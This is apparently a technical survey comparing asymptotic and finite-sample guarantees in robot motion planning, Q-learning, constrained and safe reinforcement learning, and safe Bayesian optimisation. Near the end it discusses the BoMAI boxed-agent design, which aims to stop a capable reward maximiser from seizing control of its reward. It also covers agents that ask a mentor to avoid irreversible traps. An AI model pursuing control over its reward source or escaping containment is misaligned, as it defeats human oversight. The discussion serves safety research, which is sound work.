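With r = 0.1, this is 25% for D = 0.01 and 11% for D = 0.005. Halving D again takes about 2^d times as many samples. If the radius stays the same, roughly halving the error in length therefore takes about 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 128 times as many in seven.

### Sample counts for a guaranteed path

In *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019) studied how many samples PRM needs to solve every problem with a given clearance. For a configuration space scaled to a cube with sides of length 1, they proved that there is a number of samples below which every set fails on at least one such problem, and another above which a suitable evenly spread set solves them all.

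| Clearance | Dimensions | Fewest samples that could suffice | Enough for a path | Enough for a path at most 25% too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 82 | 20,411 | 4.2 million |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4,313 | 6.4 million | 18 billion |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2,983 | 410,000 | 99 million |
| 0.05 | 6 | 786,000 | 567 million | 2.2 trillion |

The last column compares the path with the shortest one that has the stated clearance.

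These limits are manageable for the delivery robot. In a room 10 metres square where the best path keeps 10 cm away from obstacles, the relative clearance is 0.01. By the formulas, the planner then needs at least about 630 samples, and about 11,500 are enough. An arm with seven joints and the same relative clearance would need at least 2.5 trillion. Tsao and colleagues describe a five-dimensional maze with passages 0.01 wide that needs at least 9.2 billion samples, too many for the network to fit in a modern computer's memory.

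The lower limit applies to the hardest problem with a given clearance. A planner may need far fewer samples in a particular building, and real robot arms plan with far fewer than trillions. The upper limit also makes failure informative. If PRM finds no path with a large enough set of evenly spread samples, then no path with that clearance exists. A delivery robot that fails after 11,500 such samples could therefore report that there is no path with a 10 cm margin.

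### When to stop sampling

In *Sampling-based Roadmap Planners are Probably Near-Optimal after Finite Computation*, Dobson, Moustakides and Bekris (2018) derived a stopping rule for a version of PRM* with twice the usual radius. The user chooses a clearance, a permitted excess length and a probability of success, and the rule returns the number of samples at which to stop. They tested it 1,000 times per setting on a rigid object moving in three dimensions without rotating.

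| Permitted excess length | Probability requested | Samples | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 90% | 69,429 | 93% |
| 25% | 99% | 108,328 | 99.8% |

The success rates are close to the requested ones, but this doesn't show that PRM* needs so many samples. The tests counted a run as successful if it had a sample in every ball along one particular path. PRM* may have found an equally short path elsewhere with far fewer samples. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that considering several paths at once would make the bound less conservative.

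The analysis also overestimates path length because it uses the first sample in each ball, even when a later one is better placed. With the rule's ball size, a path through these first samples is on average 10% longer than the best path in three dimensions and 17% longer in seven. The rule can't certify a smaller excess however many samples the planner draws, even though PRM*'s paths keep getting shorter.

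A good estimate of the required number of samples would be especially useful in task and motion planning, where a robot has to choose a sequence of actions and find a movement for each. Some sequences are impossible, for example because one object blocks another, so the planner must decide when to give up on a movement and try a different sequence. Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP* that existing systems use a sample limit set by hand. They derive a limit from the width of the passages and the permitted probability of failure. Their planner first uses the limit for wide passages. Each time it returns to an unsolved movement, it uses the limit for narrower passages and adds samples to those it already has.

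Their bound requires random samples to cover the whole free space, including parts far from any useful path. If the delivery robot's room is nearly empty, the closed formula gives about 3.5 million samples for a 95% chance of success. Shaw and colleagues reduce the number by searching numerically for the smallest n that satisfies a tighter inequality from the same proof. Here, that gives about 1.7 million. In their experiments on planar problems, the numerical bound was still 100 to 1,000 times too high. If the same ratio held in this room, between 1,700 and 17,000 samples would be enough.

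The bound was even looser in higher dimensions. Shaw and colleagues also tried to extend it to the version of PRM that connects each sample to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, which uses less memory, but the result was too weak to guarantee anything. The numerical estimate worked better as a rule of thumb for that version than as a guarantee for the original one, and it shortened planning time on planar problems.

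### Robots that cannot turn on the spot

PRM* and FMT* must compute motions that lead exactly from one sample to another, which is hard for a quadrotor or a car with a trailer. Deshpande and How's planner, DFT*, instead builds a tree by simulating a fixed set of commands from each state. It applies to a broad class of machines that includes both examples, and it has a deterministic finite-time bound. If the commands cover the possible short movements to within a distance δ, the tree contains a path whose cost exceeds that of the best smooth path with some margin to spare by at most a constant times δ.

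Trying all 64 commands at each of six steps gives about 7 × 10¹⁰ paths. Deshpande and How prove that any tree that stays close to all smooth paths must grow exponentially with the number of steps. A planner that needs only one good path can use a smaller tree. DFT* divides the possible states into small cells and keeps only the lowest-cost path to each cell at each step, so the tree grows only polynomially. The bound on the cost increases in proportion to the cell size.

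In tests with a mass that accelerates along a line, the best path in the full tree after six steps was within about 0.65δ of the target path. The theorem's bound is 11δ, about 17 times as large. The number of commands is a bigger problem. For this system, with speeds up to 1 and a quarter of the maximum acceleration held in reserve, the theorem's conditions and the general recipe for choosing commands lead to about 10⁸¹² commands per step, while the tests used at most about 64.

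Deshpande and How acknowledge that the general recipe wastes too much computation, and they design smaller command sets for each robot. In tests on a graphics card restricted to the capacity of a small onboard computer, DFT* used these sets to find paths competitive with those of the best existing planners, and often substantially better, in similar time. For a simple wheeled robot it used 64 commands, with speeds 0.14 metres per second apart. That spacing is too coarse to meet the theorem's conditions, so the evidence that those paths are good comes from the tests.

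## How much data do learning algorithms need before their limit theorems matter?

The amount of data an algorithm needs depends far more on its settings than on its limit theorem. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, can take 100 updates or nearly 10³⁰ to halve an error, depending only on how far it moves its estimates at each update, and the same convergence theorem covers both cases. For algorithms that learn under a safety limit, many proofs concern an average over all of training, which can meet the limit even if every other policy breaks it. Some methods instead use finite-sample bounds and act only when they have enough data. These methods may never act, and their guarantees depend on assumptions that users often replace with guesses.

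### Q-learning and its theorem

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn by trial and error, so they can do without the model of the world that a planner needs. Their budget is data, counted in steps taken in the world or in a simulator. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward for taking the action and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry towards a new target:

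Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions b available in s′, γ is the discount factor, and α is the step size.

Suppose the delivery robot's table lists a value of 7 for the short route past the stairs, and α is 0.1. A simulated trip that succeeds earns 8 points, which raises the entry from 7 to 7.1. A trip that ends in a fall earns −2 points, which lowers the entry from 7 to 6.1.

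The estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if the algorithm updates every entry infinitely often and the step sizes for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The infinite sum lets the algorithm correct an initial error of any size, and the finite sum of squares makes random noise average out. A step size of 1/n at an entry's nth update meets both step-size requirements. It also seems natural because it makes each entry the average of its targets so far.

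### Old guesses in the average

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, showed with a very simple example how badly this choice can work. There is one state and one action, which earns nothing and leads back to the same state. The true value is 0, but the table starts at 1. With a step size of 1/n, each update multiplies the error by

1 − (1 − γ)/n,

so after n updates the error is roughly n^(−(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9, each halving of the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many updates as the last. At γ = 0.99, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many.

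The delay occurs even though the example has no randomness, because each target contains the table's own estimate of the next state, and the early targets contain the wrong initial guess. A plain average gives those early targets as much weight as recent ones. A step size of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) gives recent targets more weight. At γ = 0.99 and the 10,000th update, it is about 100 times as large as 1/n. With this step size, the error in the example after n updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n).

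| Step size at update n | Updates to halve the initial error, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Meets the theorem's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 530 | 7 × 10²⁹ | yes |
| 1/n^0.8 | 58 | 700,000 | yes |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 10 | 100 | yes |
| always 0.1 | 69 | 693 | no |

A discount factor of 0.99 is not extreme. It gives a reward 100 steps away about a third of its full weight, and a robot may well need that much weight on distant rewards to plan a trip across a building.

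The constant step size in the last row does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the sum of its squares is infinite. With random rewards, its estimates would fluctuate forever. But it does far better in this example than the convergent rule in the first row, on any budget a real learner could have.

Szepesvári, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, had already found an upper bound on the error with this kind of exponent for problems with many states. With a step size of 1/n, and γ close enough to 1, the error is at most of order

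1/t^(R(1−γ))

after t steps, where R is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data divided by that of the most common one. If the learner tries one action a tenth as often as another, the exponent at γ = 0.9 drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound then falls as slowly as it would at γ = 0.99 with perfectly even data. This rate is itself an asymptotic result with an unspecified constant, although Szepesvári expected that the same methods could produce bounds for finite t.

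### Samples for every entry in the table

Researchers have since worked out how the data requirement grows for most common step sizes. In the next table, H stands for 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, and ε is the largest error allowed in any entry. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples per state and action | Growth when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 |
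|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, step size 1/n | 2^H · H⁴/ε² | 10³¹ times |
| Q-learning, step size 1/n^0.8 | H⁵/ε^2.5 | 100,000 times |
| Q-learning, step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | H⁴/ε² | 10,000 times |
| Best model-based methods | H³/ε² | 1,000 times |

The third row comes from *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021), which also proves that Q-learning can't do better in general. The proof uses a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs on the order of H⁴/ε² updates. Model-based methods, which estimate the transition probabilities from the samples and then plan, match the lowest requirement possible for any method.

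Q-learning needs more data because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is then 0.5 on average, and the update passes this overestimate on to earlier states. Li and colleagues found that the extra factor disappears when there is only one action. The survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the 2021 result as the state of the art, with the same gap to model-based methods.

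Even algorithms with good convergence rates can need many samples. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, values can reach 100. Estimating every state-action value to within 0.1 then takes on the order of 10¹⁰ samples per state-action pair for Q-learning, and 10⁸ for a model-based method. A robot may choose well with far fewer samples if its actions differ in value by much more than 0.1.

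These results also assume that a simulator can supply a fresh sample for every state and action at each iteration. A robot that learns on the job sees only the states it reaches. It usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) claims the first finite-sample guarantees for classical Q-learning with such simple exploration, though for a slightly smoothed version. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) gives a bound for learners that collect data with their own changing policy. This bound depends more heavily on the horizon and the number of states and actions than the usual bounds for a fixed exploring policy, and simulations confirmed that learners with changing policies converge more slowly.

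### Violations that cancel out

A learner that must respect a safety limit needs a measure of how well it does so during training. Average cost can hide violations, because episodes below the limit offset those above it. Suppose each training episode may have an expected cost of at most 25, and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 40 and 10. Over 1,000 episodes, the average expected cost is 25, although 500 episodes exceeded the limit by 15.

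Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation. For a limit c and an expected cost Cₖ in episode k, they distinguish two totals:

- weak violation: Σ (Cₖ − c), which is 0 in the example
- strong violation: Σ max(0, Cₖ − c), which is 7,500.

Most algorithms for learning under constraints adjust a policy and a Lagrange multiplier together. Until recently, their proofs bounded only the weak total of constraint violations, in which safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. Müller and colleagues point out that driving very safely after a crash doesn't make up for the crash.

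The cancellation comes partly from the algorithms themselves, which swing back and forth like the planner in the two-action example that kept repeating two safe choices and one risky one. The average of their policies converges even though the individual policies may not. A user normally keeps the last policy, which may come from a risky phase.

To use the average that the theorem covers, the user would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint then holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy may still violate it badly.

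### Making the last policy converge

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the algorithm's final policy. Müller and colleagues obtain one by adding a bonus for random choices and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero, both with a small weight τ.

In the two-action example, where the limit on the chance of failure was 10%, the planner kept jumping between the actions. With the bonus, the probability of the risky action changes smoothly with the multiplier, so both can settle. The policy's risk settles slightly above the limit, at 11.7% for τ = 0.01 and 10.2% for τ = 0.001, because a remaining violation must balance the pull on the multiplier.

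A smaller τ gives a more accurate answer but slower convergence. Müller and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm can evaluate policies exactly, then after on the order of ε^(−10) iterations its last policy is within ε of the best value and exceeds no limit by more than ε. In an unknown environment, they bound the strong violation over K episodes by a constant times K^0.93. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduces this bound to the order of √K. Its algorithm must be given the margin by which the safest policy can stay below the limits, which a user may not know in a new environment.

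The rates differ greatly in what they imply for a user who wants to halve the error:

| Guarantee | Rate | Cost of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, last policy | ε^(−10) | 1,024 times as many iterations |
| Lu and colleagues, last policy, single loop | ε^(−3.5) | 11 times as many policy updates |
| Lu and colleagues, last policy, nested loops | ε^(−2) | 4 times as many policy updates |
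| Müller and colleagues, average strong violation | K^0.93 in total | over 10,000 times as many episodes |
| Stradi and colleagues, average strong violation | √K in total | 4 times as many episodes |

The settings differ, so the rows are not a strict ranking. Lu and colleagues study tasks without a fixed end and count evaluations of the policy gradient, the direction in which a policy improves. This count excludes the data a learner would need to estimate those gradients from experience. Their nested version solves an inner problem almost completely before each change to the multiplier. With a good starting policy, only two inner steps per change reduce the exponent from 3.5 to 2.75.

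A bound on the strong violation also limits the number of unsafe episodes, meaning those that exceed the limit by ε or more. If the total violation over K episodes is at most K^0.93, at most K^0.93/ε episodes can be unsafe. For a million episodes and ε = 0.1, this gives 3.8 million even without the constant factor, so the bound is useless. It rules out nothing until about 2 × 10¹⁴ episodes. With the √K rate, again ignoring constants and logarithms, at most 10,000 of the million episodes can be unsafe.

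Müller and colleagues' algorithm performed better in tests than its bound guarantees. They tested it in small random environments with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard algorithm kept breaking the safety limit for as long as they ran it, and changing its learning rate altered only how fast it oscillated. Their algorithm's oscillations died down. But they chose its settings by trial, because the settings from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show any benefit. The standard algorithm also scored better on weak violation, so comparing the two on that measure would have favoured the less safe method.

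None of these algorithms can avoid violations altogether. Müller and colleagues note that a learner with no information about its environment can't identify an action as unsafe before trying it.

### What happens during training

Researchers test safe-learning methods for neural networks in simulation. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium are sets of simulated robot tasks with a reward and a separate cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a much faster benchmark of this kind in *CRAX*. They trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps each, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and usually ten runs per setting. No method was best on all tasks.

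Several of these methods act only after a violation has occurred, so they do not prevent the first ones. P3O raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, and CRPO switches from increasing reward to reducing cost once its estimate of the cost exceeds the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues call a final policy safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. Training a physical robot for 500 million steps, at 20 decisions per second, would take 289 days without a break.

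Some methods do not meet the limit even at the end of training. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in Safety-Gymnasium tests with the same limit of 25, two established methods, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward than the paper's new method but never found a policy that met the limit. The new method kept to the limit better, but its learned policy also exceeded the limit frequently at the setting used.

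### Algorithms that may return nothing

An alternative is to keep the present policy until the data show, with a stated confidence, that a new one is acceptable. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed this idea in 2015 as high-confidence policy improvement, and Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, extended it to machine learning in general. They call the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution behaves in an undesirable way, and chooses a failure probability δ. The algorithm a must then satisfy

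P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the random data and a(D) is what the algorithm returns. It may return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable behaviour.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to find a promising candidate and the rest to compute an upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns no solution. This test gives a finite-time guarantee that doesn't depend on the algorithm having converged.

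How much data the test needs depends on how far the candidate is from the limit. Suppose a policy may cause harm in at most 5% of cases, and the test uses Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence:

| Harm observed in the test data | Test cases needed to accept the policy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 600 |
| 3% | 3,700 |
| 4% | 15,000 |
| 4.9% | 1.5 million |

A sharper test can reduce these numbers considerably. With no harm observed, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only 59 cases.

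One experiment, described by UMass, used records of 43,303 students to predict grades in the first three semesters from entrance exam scores. Hoeffding's margin for an average between 0 and 1 is about 0.006 with that many students, but 0.12 for a subgroup of 100. An algorithm required to make fair predictions for a small group could therefore return "no solution found" even with a large data set.

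Policy improvement needs more data because the available data came from the old policy. The algorithm has to weight each episode by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. Each use of the first action multiplies the episode's weight by 1.8, so an episode of ten such decisions can have a weight of 357. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 127,000 times as many episodes for the same margin. Sharper inequalities help, but a few heavily weighted episodes still dominate the estimate. In practice, this favours new policies that stay close to the old one.

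The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a harmful solution, not what share of the returned solutions are harmful. If every candidate is harmful and δ is 5%, the algorithm should return no solution at least 95% of the time, but everything it does return is harmful. Without a correction for repeated attempts, a user who tries again with fresh data whenever the algorithm returns no solution could have up to a 64% chance of accepting a harmful policy within twenty attempts. Repeated testing also raises the risk for a planner that retests a route until the result is clean.

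*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm is also limited to certifying solutions it finds itself and can't regulate a policy someone else trained. The paper adds that high-probability guarantees like these are more conservative than some alternatives but protect better against the worst outcomes.

### Testing only settings known to be safe

Seldonian algorithms use existing data, whereas safe Bayesian optimisation chooses its own experiments and tries to keep each one safe. An engineer might use it to tune a controller on a real robot, where testing a bad setting could cause a crash.

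SafeOpt, the standard algorithm, looks for the setting x with the best performance f(x) and must never test a setting whose performance is below a threshold h. It starts from a few settings known to be safe and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting.
2. Take μ(x) − β · σ(x) and μ(x) + β · σ(x) as lower and upper limits on f(x).
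3. Add a new setting to the safe set if a safe setting nearby has such a high lower limit that f can't fall below h in between. This uses a known limit L on how steeply f can change.
4. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set, test the one with the widest interval.

If the intervals contain f everywhere and at every step with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting. This is an anytime guarantee. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a version for several constraints, which holds even if an adversary chooses the functions, as long as their norms stay within a given bound. The norm measures how large and how rapidly varying a function is, relative to the statistical model's assumptions.

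The proof requires a valid β, which is the norm of f plus a term for measurement noise. But in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that every implementation they knew of instead used a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, 3 or 4, for which the proof does not hold.

They tested the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with a norm of 10. A valid β for this function is therefore more than 10, which is more than five times the common choice of 2.

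| Choice of β | Runs that tested an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, true norm of 10 | 0 |
| Valid formula, norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

With δ = 1%, the formula permits about 100 unsafe runs. The failure rate for β = 2 depends on the function. In a separate test with 100 functions, the intervals for β = 2 missed the true function somewhere in 27% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between functions. That test also checked the intervals far from any data, where errors are more likely.

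Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that fixed values of β have worked in real applications. An engineer who can tolerate a few crashes may reasonably choose β by trial and error. But SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one crash is unacceptable, so β cannot be chosen that way.

Even with the valid formula, the user has to know the norm of an unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound on it from ordinary knowledge of a machine. Setting the norm very high may make the intervals so wide that the algorithm never leaves its initial safe set. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this norm.

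*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes to overestimate the norm from the data as they come in, rather than guess it blindly. But a finite number of measurements can't rule out a sharp dip between them, so any such estimate requires a further assumption about the function.

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety test. It needs only L and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a performance of y at one setting, it treats another setting at distance d as safe if

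y − E − L · d ≥ h.

With y = 5, E = 1, L = 2 and h = 0, every setting within a distance of 2 is certain to be safe, however many tests have been run. β now affects only which safe setting the algorithm tries next, so the engineer can adjust it freely during the run.

LoSBO has no proof that it finds the best safe setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they never saw this in their experiments. The safety guarantee requires a correct L. If the performance in the example could change by 4 per unit of distance instead of 2, a setting at distance 2 that passed the test could have a performance as low as −4. Engineers are more likely to have a reliable limit on a slope than on an abstract norm, but they need it before the first test, because estimating it from data would itself require safe tests.

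## What is a limit theorem worth when one mistake cannot be undone?

A limit theorem by itself gives no protection against an irreversible mistake. The mistake can happen during the finite period that the theorem doesn't cover, and the theorem may still hold afterwards because the agent is doing as well as anyone could from the state the mistake left it in. Several newer methods have guarantees that hold from the agent's first step onward, but they rely on a mentor who knows how to avoid such mistakes, and their bounds are mostly too loose to use directly.

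### How a true theorem can cover a broken robot

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The limit of a sequence stays the same whatever its first million terms are.
2. A catastrophe can happen during the first million steps.
3. After a catastrophe, the agent may never again reach the states where its good behaviour would matter.

The premise about limits is a mathematical fact. Whether a catastrophe can happen early depends on the setting, since a simulator or a strict shield may protect a robot while it learns. The agent's ability to recover depends on the world. The delivery robot can pick up a parcel it drops, but it can't repair itself after falling down the stairs.

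Where all three premises hold, a risk per step that goes to zero is not enough to keep the agent safe. If the chance of a catastrophe at step n is 1/(n + 1), a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, just as errors with probability 1/n keep recurring. If the chance is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving for ever, but a 25% chance of being destroyed at the first step. A theorem that guarantees only that the risk per step goes to zero does not distinguish between these two cases.

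### Traps and ergodicity

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes the agent's regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. The bottom of the staircase is a trap because a robot that falls there loses all its later deliveries. The short route is worth more on a single trip, but over a working life of 50 deliveries or more, always taking the long route earns more on average.

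A learner that doesn't know where the traps are can't reliably avoid them. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. A second world swaps the two actions. The learner has no evidence about which world it is in before its first action, which can determine all its future reward. Whatever rule it follows, it loses on average at least half of the possible reward in one of the two worlds.

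Most proofs in reinforcement learning assume that every mistake can be undone. They usually do this by assuming ergodicity, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe as the property that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Other proofs assume that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode. The convergence theorem for Q-learning needs a similar assumption, because it requires the learner to update every entry in its table infinitely often, which a permanently broken robot cannot do.

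These assumptions are reasonable in a simulator, but the same algorithms are dangerous in a world with traps. Kosoy notes that they eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions.

One can also prove theorems without assuming that mistakes are recoverable, by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that, by this standard, an agent that has walked into "Hell" counts as a success, since all actions there are equally good.

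### An agent that must try everything

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a guarantee of this forgiving kind. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1 as the history h grows.

V(h) is the value of the agent's policy after the history h, and V\*(h) is the best value any policy could achieve from that point, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A weaker version requires only that the gap between them, averaged over time, goes to zero. A computable environment is any world whose probabilities a program could calculate. It may contain traps and may never return to the same state.

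Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong version of asymptotic optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, a randomising agent that meets it, provided the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It has only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration fades.

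The 2020 paper shows that, with probability 1, every event in a strongly asymptotically optimal agent's life either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. The event can be the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops getting such chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated, because a capable machine in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

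The proof uses a possibility that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the robot has passed the stairs 99 times. Some computable world is identical to the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 100th pass. If the robot kept getting the chance to make that pass and never took it, it would fall short of the optimum in that world every time, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. It must therefore make the 100th pass, and for the same reason the 101st. With a 2% risk on each pass, its chance of surviving 1,000 passes is about two in a billion, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

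This argument needs the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the real world has a value approaching 1. An agent that already received nearly the maximum reward forever would lose nothing by ignoring the imaginary prize. The assumption still allows occasional maximum rewards. Cohen and colleagues add that all known asymptotically optimal agents explore this much even where the assumption fails.

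### What the exploration theorem leaves open

The theorem is also a limit theorem, so it doesn't establish when the destruction will happen. Suppose the robot explores at step t with probability 1/t, and each exploration carries a 2% risk of a fall. The robot will eventually fall with probability 1, but it has a 75% chance of surviving its first million steps. That chance drops to 50% only after about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 20 million years at one step per second. The objection that asymptotic safety proofs ignore finite time therefore also applies to this proof of danger.

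The result also assumes that the robot must perform well in every computable world. If a designer knows that staircases do not lead to heaven, they can exclude the world where they do, and the proof no longer shows that the robot must head for the stairs. The term "incapacitated" covers some harmless cases too. If the building's owner fences off every staircase and removes every other hazard, the robot counts as incapacitated even though it still delivers parcels well.

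The theorem also does not apply to an agent that only maximises expected reward under its beliefs. Such an agent may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or perhaps gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent may therefore miss the higher reward permanently, which seems a sensible sacrifice where exploration can kill. But this reasoning does not make its early experiments safe.

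Cohen concluded in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or another trusted party. The paper's own agent, Mentee, does this by asking a mentor to act whenever it expects to learn enough from watching. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero.

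In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, a fifth of the squares held traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. The grid was unusually dangerous, but the test shows that exploration can lead an agent into a trap long before any limit theorem applies. Mentee still has no overall safety guarantee, because it may misjudge a fatal action as good when it acts on its own.

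### An agent in a sealed room

Traps also threaten people if the agent is powerful. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worry that a highly capable reward maximiser would seize control of whatever supplies its reward. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only show text to the operator, who replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward. That reward is already fixed by the time its text could affect the outside world, so gaining power there cannot increase it.

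But BoMAI has to learn this. It might instead adopt a model in which its reward is a number in the computer's memory, which someone outside could later change. That model may predict everything BoMAI has seen. To discourage such models, the design multiplies a model's initial weight by β for every memory cell the model uses during an episode. With β = 0.1, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with a ten-billionth of the weight it would have without them.

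Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that makes outside influence worthwhile needs more memory than the true model, since it must track the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, they prove that as β goes to zero, the probability that BoMAI uses only "benign" models from some episode onward goes to 1. A benign model gives BoMAI no reason to influence the outside world. BoMAI also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when exploration seems useful.

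The theorem sets no limit on how late that episode can come. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), concedes that for the time before it "we can only offer informal claims". One of these is that a dangerous plan requires detailed knowledge of the outside world, while a single belief, that no reward comes after the door opens, is enough to make the agent unambitious. BoMAI may well learn that belief first, but this is a guess that the theorem doesn't support. The choice of β also seems to involve a tradeoff. A smaller β makes eventual safety more certain, but it also penalizes the true model relative to cruder ones that use less memory, which could delay that safety.

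Simulating the world this way is far beyond any real computer. The design is most useful for its reasoning about incentives. The sealed room also limits the agent's influence during an episode from the start, if it really is sealed.

### Cosmic rays and the demand for certainty

Eventual safety may be all that anyone can prove. Even if an agent correctly learns what people want from what it observes, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in computer memory, so they have a positive probability of writing exactly that sequence. The agent therefore can't be safe for its whole life with probability 1. It could still be asymptotically safe, because flipped bits remain rare in the long run and a competent learner would allow for them.

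This shows only that the risk isn't zero. If the fatal sequence required 100 particular bits to flip, each independently with a chance of one in a billion, the probability would be 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. A guarantee of lifetime safety with probability 1 − δ could easily allow for a risk that small. PAC-type bounds, which would limit the agent's shortfall at a finite time t, may also be possible in restricted settings such as finite MDPs. Where there are traps, such a bound would also have to cover the time before t.

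Cosmic rays are a reason to give up certainty but not finite-time guarantees, because an asymptotic guarantee wouldn't protect an agent from a fatal bit flip in the first week either.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning addresses the early period of learning by letting the agent hand over any decision to an advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than ε. The agent also starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor, and one of them must be true.

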